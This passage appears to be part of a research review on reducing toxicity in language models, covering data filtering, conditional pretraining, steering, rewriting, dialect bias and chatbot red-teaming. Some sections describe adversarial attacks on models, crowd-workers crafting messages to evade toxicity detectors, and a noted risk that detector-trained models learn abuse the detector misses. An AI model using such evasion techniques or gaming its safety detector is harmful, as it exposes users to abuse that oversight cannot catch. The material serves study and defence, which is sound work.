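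The higher figure may be partly an artefact. In GPT-2's corpus, Perspective flagged between 4.1% and 5.0% of the pages for each of eight attributes, from flirtation to threat. In the replica, the shares ranged from 1.4% for severe toxicity to 7.9% for flirtation, which is more like the spread one would expect from attributes that measure different things. Perhaps GPT-2's corpus contained a batch of unusual pages that scored high on every attribute.

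The replica lists the URL of every page, so the team could trace where at least 2.3 million pages that also appear in GPT-2's corpus came from. At least 63,000 of these had circulated on forums that Reddit has banned or quarantined, including 40,000 from r/The_Donald and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. At least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability, and less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages.

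Without a prompt, GPT-2 wrote toxic text in about 1.6% of attempts, slightly below the share of toxic pages in either corpus. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because an attempt is 20 tokens long and a page is much longer. But they are close enough to suggest that GPT-2's output was toxic about as often as its training text.

### Further training on selected pages

If a model learns abusive language from its training data, further training on clean text might reduce it. To test this, Gehman and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for three more passes over about 150,000 pages from the least toxic 2% of the replica, none of which scored above 0.032. They trained a second copy on the most toxic 2%, which had an average score of 0.59.

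A third copy of the model was trained on a random sample of pages, each starting with a control token that labeled it toxic or non-toxic. In testing, every prompt started with the non-toxic token. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations, and perplexity on ordinary web text.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
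| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 18.0 |
| Trained further on non-toxic pages | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 18.6 |
| Control tokens | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 18.9 |
| Trained further on toxic pages | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 18.5 |

On non-toxic prompts, further training on clean pages lowered the minimum rate of toxic continuations consistent with these figures from 2.6% to about 1.0%, while barely raising perplexity. It didn't erase what the model had learned before. Of the 1,225 prompts that led all five original models to produce text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more, 327 still did so with every modified version of GPT-2.

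The control tokens probably had so little effect because the non-toxic marker gave the model almost no information. If about 2% of the pages in the random sample were toxic, the other 98% had the non-toxic marker, so text after that marker would look almost exactly like ordinary web text. The model would also have trained on only about 3,000 pages with the toxic marker for contrast.

Training on clean text worked much less well for Liu and colleagues, whose non-toxic expert for DExperts was only slightly less toxic than plain GPT-2. They chose its training text by human ratings, whereas Gehman and colleagues chose the text that Perspective rated least toxic and then used Perspective to score the trained model's output. Some of the fall from 0.48 to 0.23 may therefore come from using the same classifier for both steps.

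*Quark* (Lu et al., 2022) gives the model a more informative marker. The model writes many continuations, and a detector scores them. The method sorts them into equal-sized bands from worst to best, puts a different marker in front of the continuations in each band, and trains the model on them with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The model then writes new text after the marker for the best band, and the cycle repeats. As in reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own output, but each round uses ordinary next-token training.

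*Quark* works for any property that a program can score. In one example of training to reduce repetition, a standard model's text had an officer promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963, while the *Quark* model's text had him promoted once, to major general. For toxicity, the score comes from a detector, so the model can also learn to write abuse that the detector misses.

### Labels from the start of training

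Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argued against letting a model learn bad habits and then training them away. They added the labels during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. A reward model (a program that scores how acceptable a text is) supplies a label $c$ for each stretch of text, and the language model learns to predict tokens given that label:

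$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid c,\,x_{<t})$$

Conditional training labels training text as good or bad. The model can still learn facts and vocabulary from offensive text, but it learns to associate such text with the bad label. Users then start their prompts with the good label. This method cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts designed to provoke such output. The models did about as well on other tasks as normally trained ones. Conditional training also worked much better than normal pretraining followed by further training on the same kind of feedback.

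*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, compares five ways to use the scores during pretraining and reports an exception for toxicity. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scored text instead of labelling them, was more robust when testers deliberately tried to provoke toxic text. The thesis also cites a 2023 follow-up that got good results for toxicity after labelling only a fraction of the data.

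Labels reduce toxicity more on some tests than on others. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their method with two earlier labelling schemes on a model with one billion parameters. One scheme adds the Perspective score to the text, and the other adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." On ToxiGen prompts, toxicity on a 0 to 100 scale fell from 41 to 22 with the first scheme and to 19 with the second. On RealToxicityPrompts, it fell only from 31 to 28 and 30, respectively.

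### What a filter removes

Most developers of large models from 2019 to 2023 removed text they considered harmful or low-quality from the training data. Google trained T5, an early model, on a corpus that excluded any page containing a word on a blocklist. According to Dan and colleagues, current pipelines often combine language identification, quality filters and toxicity classifiers.

Supporters of filtering toxic text from training data argue that a model can't repeat what it never read. Critics reply that a model can avoid toxic text only if it can recognise it, which requires having seen it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how filtering affects models' ability to recognise toxic text and their tendency to write it. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on a version of C4, a corpus of web pages, without its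 usual blocklist. They removed every page above a chosen Perspective toxicity score, except for one model, where they removed the least toxic pages instead.

To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples from three collections of toxic and harmless text, then tested it on new examples. They also tested it on questions unrelated to toxicity. The first two results columns show scores out of 100 on RealToxicityPrompts. The last three show average changes relative to the unfiltered model, and toxic output there also includes results from other prompts about gender, race and religion.

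| Pages removed | Data kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6 | 87.8 | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 84.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | 81.1 | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | 71.3 | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 65.2 | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
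| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 55.0 | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, but models trained on the most strictly filtered data still produced a good deal of it. A page with a low overall score can still contain an abusive sentence, and Perspective misses abuse in civil language, so in practice nobody can remove all toxic text from a corpus. A model can also form an insult from words that are harmless elsewhere, especially if the prompt is already hostile.

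Filtering reduced recognition only slightly until the filter became very strict. Removing pages scoring above 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. At a threshold of 0.3, recognition fell mainly on DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to fool classifiers. Accuracy on its fourth round dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while accuracy on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A model that has read little abuse can apparently learn to spot typical hate speech from labelled examples but struggles more with deliberately difficult cases.

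The changes in question answering are harder to attribute because a stricter filter also leaves less text to learn from, but quantity alone doesn't seem to explain them. Longpre and colleagues also used a quality filter that keeps pages resembling Wikipedia and books. At its strictest setting, it kept only 46% of the data, yet question answering improved by 0.7%. Question answering also improved with the reversed toxicity filter, which removed 8% of the data. Some of the text that Perspective flags therefore seems to be useful for other reasons.

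In the Pile, a corpus with labelled sources, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source but also ranked among the best on predicted quality. Leaving books out of the training data reduced toxic output by 6.2% and toxicity recognition by 1.3%, while leaving out Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%. Filtering for quality also made models more toxic, perhaps because the filter favours text that resembles books.

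Toxicity filtering had weaker effects on the Pile. With a threshold of 0.3, toxic output fell by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%. Stricter filtering didn't always lower scores on toxic prompts, which rose from 80.4 at a threshold of 0.9 to 83.3 at 0.7. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The trend across six models trained on C4 is much better evidence than any single comparison.

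Perspective both selected the pages and scored the output for toxicity, so this evaluation is circular too. The recognition tests don't have this problem, because their labels came from other sources. A filter built on Perspective can also remove harmless text by minority speakers, and Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on filtered data became worse at predicting such text.

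They conclude that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. They never tried to detoxify the models, so their experiments don't test that advice. A model that classifies hate speech well may be no easier to stop from writing it.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues tested the missing step. They expected a model that had read more abuse to represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress. The reasoning starts from the idea that a model represents a feature of text, such as toxicity or a topic, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. A model usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

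$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so if the toxicity direction overlaps with the informality direction by 0.8, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from informality by 80% as much. In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to represent, the patterns from a rare source were the most entangled. As their share of the training data grew, their entanglement fell to about the average.

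The team then trained one-billion-parameter models, based on the open model Olmo, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The proportion of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. The team trained two models at each proportion, from different random starting points.

They trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the 25% model than for the clean one. But the 25% model had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate. This matters because the team's main detoxification method, inference-time intervention, uses only the best heads. It shifts the output of 30 heads away from the toxic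 direction as the model generates text, by an adjustable amount.

Without detoxification, the models became more toxic as the dose rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the dose reached 10% and then rose, but stayed below the clean model's. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on 3,000 prompts from each collection, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a method of preference training. The perplexities are calculated from the published losses, assuming natural logarithms.

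| Model and method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no detoxification | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| 10% toxic, no detoxification | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
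| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

The same steering strength has a larger effect on the 10% model but can also degrade its language more. A fairer comparison matches the two models on perplexity, which pairs the 10% model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering. On ToxiGen, the 10% model is then much less toxic (8.2 against 19.8), but on RealToxicityPrompts it has no advantage (14.3 against 13.3). The classifiers used to locate toxicity in the heads were trained on ToxiGen statements. If the steering used the directions those classifiers learned, that could explain why it worked best on ToxiGen.

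The DPO result is stronger evidence. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO lowered the clean model's score by only 1.5 points and the 10% model's by 33 points, and the two models had nearly the same perplexity afterward. The effect was much smaller with supervised training on example conversations, after which the 10% model scored 25.8 and the clean model 28.0. Whether toxic data helps later therefore depends heavily on the detoxification method.

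Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say they have given a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. Their only toxic source was 4chan, and its posts differ from C4 in being short, conversational and full of slang as well as toxic. The study has no model trained on C4 plus posts from a friendly forum, which would have shown whether the benefit comes from the abuse or from the informal language.

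The paper also tests an automated attack that adds adversarial text to malicious requests. With both models under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors. Strong steering also nearly doubled the 10% model's perplexity, so some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer write a coherent answer.

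Longpre and colleagues' results are consistent with these. In both studies, models trained on more toxic text generated more of it and were better at recognising it. Adding 4chan posts makes sense only for a developer who is certain to detoxify the model afterwards. Anyone who publishes the base model would release a considerably more toxic model than one trained without them.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

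Deleting a page also loses whatever else it contained. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only the abuse from toxic texts and keep the rest of the content. They prompted a three-billion-parameter language model to rewrite each text politely, and used a smaller model trained on the toxic texts to help steer it. At each step, the method lowers the logits of the tokens that the smaller model scores highest relative to the larger one. DExperts uses its anti-expert in a similar way but adjusts every candidate token.

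The method produces several rewrites $y$ of each original $a$ and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\text{Score}(a,y)=\lambda\,(1-t(y))+(1-\lambda)\,s(a,y)$$

Here $t$ is the toxicity score from Detoxify, $s$ measures similarity of meaning, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.85, higher than the 0.775 for a more faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.95.

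The team applied this method to DynaHate, the dataset that had been hardest for Longpre and colleagues' filtered models, and trained four existing models further on the rewritten texts. Each model then continued each ToxiGen statement 25 times. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on the kinds of hate covered in training and from 0.40 to 0.19 on statements about disability, which the training texts did not cover. (The abstract gives the first drop as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of two rival methods.) For Llama 2 7B, the probability on the covered kinds of hate fell from 0.59 to 0.16.

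The models also wrote worse. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT-2 XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for Llama 2. The number of different word pairs relative to length, a measure of variety, fell by about half in both. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by only one to two percentage points. A model that writes repetitive text is less likely to produce an insult in 25 attempts, so some of the fall in toxicity may come from the loss of variety.

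Shao and colleagues trained four models that had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, rather than pretraining a model on a rewritten corpus. Although they present their method as a way to remove toxicity at the source, the experiment is closer to Gehman and colleagues' further training on clean pages. It also lacks a comparison with further training on ordinary polite text, which would show how much the rewriting itself contributed. The quality of the rewriting did matter, because GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell only to 0.48 when the larger model rewrote the texts from instructions alone, without the steering. However, the researchers used Detoxify both to select the rewrites and to score the trained models, which may have made the full method look more effective than it was.

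A more basic problem is that the method aims to preserve meaning, and the meaning of hate speech is often harmful even without offensive words. If someone writes that all members of a religion are criminals and adds a slur, a faithful rewrite drops the slur and keeps the accusation. A model trained on enough of these rewrites could learn to express contempt in polite language, which toxicity detectors often miss. Shao and colleagues relied on automatic measures of quality and acknowledge that they did not conduct a systematic human evaluation.

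### From small models to large ones

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so the controlled comparisons of filtering and of added toxic data used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their main result for base models probably holds for larger ones too, because base models of any size learn to imitate their corpus, and GPT-3 was about as toxic as a version of GPT-2 with far fewer parameters. Filtering a large corpus should therefore make a base model less toxic, though by how much will depend on the corpus and the filtering threshold.

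The loss in recognition is less certain. Longpre and colleagues measured it after training each model on thousands of labelled examples, whereas people now usually ask a large chat model to judge a text without such training. They suspect the results would be similar without it but couldn't test this. One reason for caution is that model size can change how much a choice about training data matters. In another of their experiments, models with 1.5 billion parameters did worse when their training data was older or newer than the test data, while models with 20 million parameters showed almost no such effect.

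The 10% dose is even harder to transfer to other models. Li and colleagues call 10% the best amount for their small models and advise developers to find their own. Their explanation depends on how crowded a model's internal directions are, and a larger model has more dimensions but also more features to fit into them. Current chat models also go through far more preference training than these small models did, which could widen or erase the gap between clean and toxic pretraining.

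The total amount of toxic text may also matter more than its share. In this experiment, a 10% share was about two billion tokens of 4chan posts. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain as much if only one token in 5,000 came from such posts, and a filter that misses as much toxic text as the ones tested here could easily let that through. If the total matters more, a large model trained on filtered data may already have been trained on enough abuse to recognise it, and adding more would help little. Testing this would require varying the share and the total separately in models of several sizes.

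## Human ratings and dialect tests of detoxified models

Most figures for how well detoxification works come from automatic detectors. Two studies from 2021 also used human ratings of detoxified models' output, and measured how well these models still handled text by and about minority groups.

### Ratings of detoxified output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a base model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and tested three ways of making it less toxic. The first was to train the model from scratch only on pages that scored at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of C4 respectively. The second was to filter the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter kept the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third was PPLM, which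 steers the model with a small classifier.

The table gives the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts over 25 continuations. The last column is the correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
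| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, output filter, PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

PPLM's effect was between the large one that Gehman and colleagues reported and the negligible one that Liu and colleagues found. On non-toxic prompts, data filtering and the output filter together removed nearly all measured toxicity, and adding PPLM made no further difference.

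The team used 49 contractors from Google's labelling platform as raters. At least three of them rated each of 300 continuations per model version, judging whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. For example, after "Poor people don't deserve to live in", they were instructed to count "nice houses" as toxic and "squalor" as harmless. High-scoring continuations were rare, so the team included more of them and weighted the ratings to compensate.

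The raters' average toxicity ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores, which confirmed that detoxification worked. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, including an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95.

This can happen without Perspective getting any worse. Once harmless texts heavily outnumber toxic ones, as they do in some forums, even a low rate of false alarms produces most of the flags. A method can then lower measured toxicity mainly by avoiding harmless text that Perspective would flag.

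Perspective's agreement with the human raters fell after data filtering and output filtering but rose with PPLM. The version with all three methods had only three samples in Perspective's highest band. The output filter's classifier kept most of its agreement with the raters, with a correlation of 0.59 for the standard model and 0.54 after the strictest data filtering. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective because the team used its scores to choose which texts to include more often, which concentrated Perspective's mistakes in the sample.

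Among continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the standard model to 30.2% after the strictest data filtering. The share could rise this much without the model writing more about gay people, if filtering reduced the number of other flagged continuations. For example, if 4 of 100 flagged continuations contain the word, removing 87 of the others raises the share to 4 out of 13, or 31%. It is also uncertain how many flags were wrong. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

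### Why raters disagree

Agreement among raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48 across all versions, close to the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues found for Wikipedia comments. One continuation described people hearing a fatal motorbike accident from more than 1.5 km away. Three raters called the text harmless, two called it toxic and two were unsure.

The rating instructions didn't specify whether news about war or crime could be toxic, or how to treat sarcasm, quoted abuse and rudeness towards Nazis. Clearer instructions would probably resolve some of these cases. Slurs that members of a group use among themselves are harder to judge, because their toxicity depends on who is speaking and a language model belongs to no group. Welbl and colleagues think models generally shouldn't use such words, but accept that some applications may need them.

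Human ratings can expose a detector's false alarms. But the team adapted its instructions for raters from Perspective's own, so the ratings show how well Perspective applies its definition of toxicity, not whether that definition is good. The team also counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as the same, which hides any change in severity. The raters found the detoxified text about as grammatical and comprehensible as the original, but they didn't see PPLM's most repetitive output, which the team had discarded.

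About 62% of the raters said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text, even though the team kept the share of texts with high toxicity scores below 30%. This limits how much output researchers can reasonably ask people to read.

### Text about minorities and in their dialects

A detoxified model should become worse at predicting abuse but not other text. Welbl and colleagues tested this by measuring loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The strictest data filter raised the loss by 0.9 on the most toxic pages, multiplying perplexity by about 2.5, and by 0.17 on the least toxic pages, a factor of about 1.2. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

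Data filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but after filtering the loss rose more for sentences about female actors. It also rose more for sentences about ethnic minorities than for those about European Americans. The increase was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the standard model had predicted those best.

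The standard model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), the study's term for the English associated with White speakers. This means its perplexity was more than twice as high on the African-American English tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

When the team used the tweets as prompts, Perspective gave continuations of the African-American English ones a higher toxicity probability, at 0.72 against 0.59 for the standard model and 0.22 against 0.14 after filtering. Human raters found hardly any difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards. Perspective's bias against the dialect could explain the disagreement. However, the team collected only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, and the standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so they could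 have missed a real gap of several percentage points.

Loss can also miss serious bias. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln\epsilon}{n}$$

If a filter accepted only one in 100 million texts about female actors, the model would practically never write about them, yet the loss per token on a 100-token text would rise by no more than $18.4/100\approx 0.18$. A large increase in loss for one group is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

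### The same tweets in two dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared the dialects more directly. They used tweets in African-American English that other researchers had paired with versions in White-aligned English that kept the same content. They also collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and used Perspective to exclude toxic tweets from all three sets.

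The team detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that picked the least toxic of ten continuations. They measured perplexity only for the first three, because the filter acts on finished text and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

All three detoxification methods made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, but perplexity increased more for African-American English and for tweets that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's strength increased.

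The figure of 400 is hard to translate into practical harm. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the team used 0.3 for the main comparison. GeDi can evidently still write text at settings where it predicts other people's text very poorly.

The team therefore also had GPT-2 and its detoxified versions continue 50 half-tweets in each dialect. Three crowd-workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2. They found the continuations from all four methods less toxic, but preferred plain GPT-2's fluency to that of every method except further training. Quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English, and the biggest drop was in staying on topic. GeDi continued the White-aligned version of one tweet with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", and the African-American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors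 u".

Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, and the crowd-workers' ratings may also be biased. Xu and colleagues attribute biased training labels partly to raters who don't know African-American English, and such raters could also misjudge how well a continuation fits the dialect.

### From biased labels to a weaker model

Xu and colleagues' explanation starts with biased training data, which Dixon and colleagues and Sap and colleagues had already described. Detectors trained on such data learn to treat identity terms and African-American English as signs of toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' sample, Perspective gave 27.9% of tweets in African-American English a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English.

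Detoxification then passes the error on to the language model. Further training on "non-toxic" comments shows the model few examples of the dialect, while PPLM and GeDi steer it away from dialect words as it writes. Suppose GeDi's second model considers a text 50% likely to be non-toxic if the next word is in dialect and 90% likely if it is the standard equivalent. GeDi makes the dialect word less likely relative to the other by a factor of

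$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{\omega}$$

This is 1.8 at a strength of 1 and about 357 at a strength of 10, so a modest bias in the labels can almost entirely stop the model from using the word.

The mechanism is plausible and fits the finding that stronger detoxification widened the gap, but neither study isolated it. The models in Xu and colleagues' study learned what counts as toxic from online comments but were tested on tweets. Any such mismatch could hurt a model most on a dialect that was rare in its training data. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to repeat the detoxification with corrected labels and see whether the gap shrinks.

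Correcting the labels is also the most direct remedy. Xu and colleagues suggest better instructions for raters, finer labelling schemes and training methods that tolerate biased data, though they note that such methods were still far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers could avoid the trade-off. Researchers have since studied filters designed to spare dialect, but in 2026 Dan and colleagues still list the suppression of legitimate dialect and identity-related expression as an unsolved problem.

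### Dialect tests of newer models

Current chat models could acquire a similar bias through preference training, which often uses a reward model to score answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When rule-based programs converted the prompts and answers into African-American English, all 17 models picked the better answer less often, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was written in standard English, one reward model scored a refusal higher, but in the dialect version it scored an answer that gave a PIN higher.

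All 17 reward models also scored standard English higher than the text converted to African-American English, but the reason may be that the converted text was unnatural, rather than the dialect itself. Speakers of African-American English had rated the output of the program that respelled words only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African-American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect, because Mire and colleagues had no prompts for these pairs and left the prompt field empty.

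Chat models seem to favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred standard continuations even after text in African-American English. The preference was strongest with constructions such as "ain't nobody". Part of it may arise because Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions, while the dialect sentences came from real tweets, and machine-written text may be easier for language models to predict. All six models had also gone through instruction training, so the results can't show whether safety training caused the preference or the base models already had it, as GPT-2 did.

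The study reduced the preference by shifting the models' internal vectors towards the dialect, with little loss of fluency in standard English. But more dialect isn't always better. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' attempts at the dialect contained grammatical errors and reinforced stereotypes.

Chat models also perform less well in African-American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when researchers reworded questions in African-American or Singaporean English. This overstates the net drop because the researchers counted only questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, leaving out any that the models got right only after the rewording.

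One comparison suggests that safety training doesn't cause models' lower accuracy on questions in African-American English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found only a 1% difference in accuracy on these questions between Llama 3.1 8B and an uncensored version. The uncensored version's answers scored 11% higher for readability, which the paper interprets as a stronger tendency to simplify answers for dialect speakers. But the uncensored version may write more plainly for everyone.

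Safety training may affect refusals differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which had to continue Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals increased when users described themselves as Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African-American English. Answers to dialect prompts were also more negative in tone, especially about religion and politics. Haq and Saldías conclude that explicit mentions of identity trigger the safeguards but dialect does not. However, their dialect prompt was an artificial line beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have been responding to its casual tone.

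## Chatbot and red-teaming experiments

In prompting studies, a model continues half a sentence, and researchers judge the continuation by itself. A chatbot's reply also depends on the user's message, and the user may be trying to provoke the bot. In 2016, users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into sending racist and sexual tweets, and the company shut it down. Later experiments therefore looked at whole exchanges, many of them deliberately hostile.

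### Messages written to fool a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, built an ordinary toxicity detector and paid people to find offensive messages it missed. They trained the first version on Wikipedia comments, where it had an F1 of 0.83 for offensive comments. Crowd-workers then wrote messages they considered offensive but the detector classified as safe. "Offensive" meant anything unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the team retrained the detector on them and the workers tried again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original detector and the newest one.

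Workers could earn up to five points at a time for fooling the detectors. They averaged 4.56 in the first round but 1.6 in the third. When the team asked workers for offensive messages without giving them a detector to fool, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. In the adversarial rounds, the share with profanity fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. Instead of profanity, workers relied on negation, facts that readers have to know, and figurative language such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

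The table shows F1 for offensive messages, as a percentage, for three versions of the detector.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Third adversarial round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia comments and ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 59.9 |

The zero results from the study design, because workers could submit only messages that the original detector had passed. The other two rows are a fairer comparison, and they show that adversarial examples helped far more than the same number of ordinary ones. But the adversarial examples also led to more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85% to 71%, while recall rose from 82% to 86%.

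In a fourth round, workers saw part of a polite conversation between two strangers and wrote the next message. Their average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the best detector so far. They could write messages that were offensive only as replies, such as "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who had said they loved reading. Dinan and colleagues also give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which sounds friendly on its own but not as a reply to someone who had asked whether to hurt themselves.

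Giving the detector the earlier conversation raised its F1 from 59.0 to 66.4 when the input marked where the conversation ended and the new message began, but by only 3.7 points without that marking. Adding the conversation lowered the F1 of a much simpler classifier, which averages the vectors of all the words in its input, from 37.1 to 23.6, probably because the polite conversation outweighed the one offensive message.

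An F1 of 59.0 without any context suggests that many of these messages were recognisable on their own. However, the classifier may have partly relied on differences in style, because the harmless examples came from an existing collection of small talk and the offensive ones from workers trying to fool a detector.

### Screening both sides of the conversation

Some of the same researchers then studied the chatbot's own messages in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). They used BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on Reddit threads and then on a smaller set of polite conversations. They cite research suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot may include unprovoked abuse from the person. A bot trained without any examples of abuse wouldn't learn how to respond to it, so cleaning the training data can't be the whole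 solution.

In the main method, a classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the bot sent a stock reply instead. One version of this reply began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". In another, the bot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested one of 1,087 safe topics at random.

To train the classifier, the team paid crowd-workers to hold 5,784 conversations with various bots and try to make them say something offensive. The conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40% were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Several later studies used the resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, to train their classifiers. When the team told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages but got more offensive replies.

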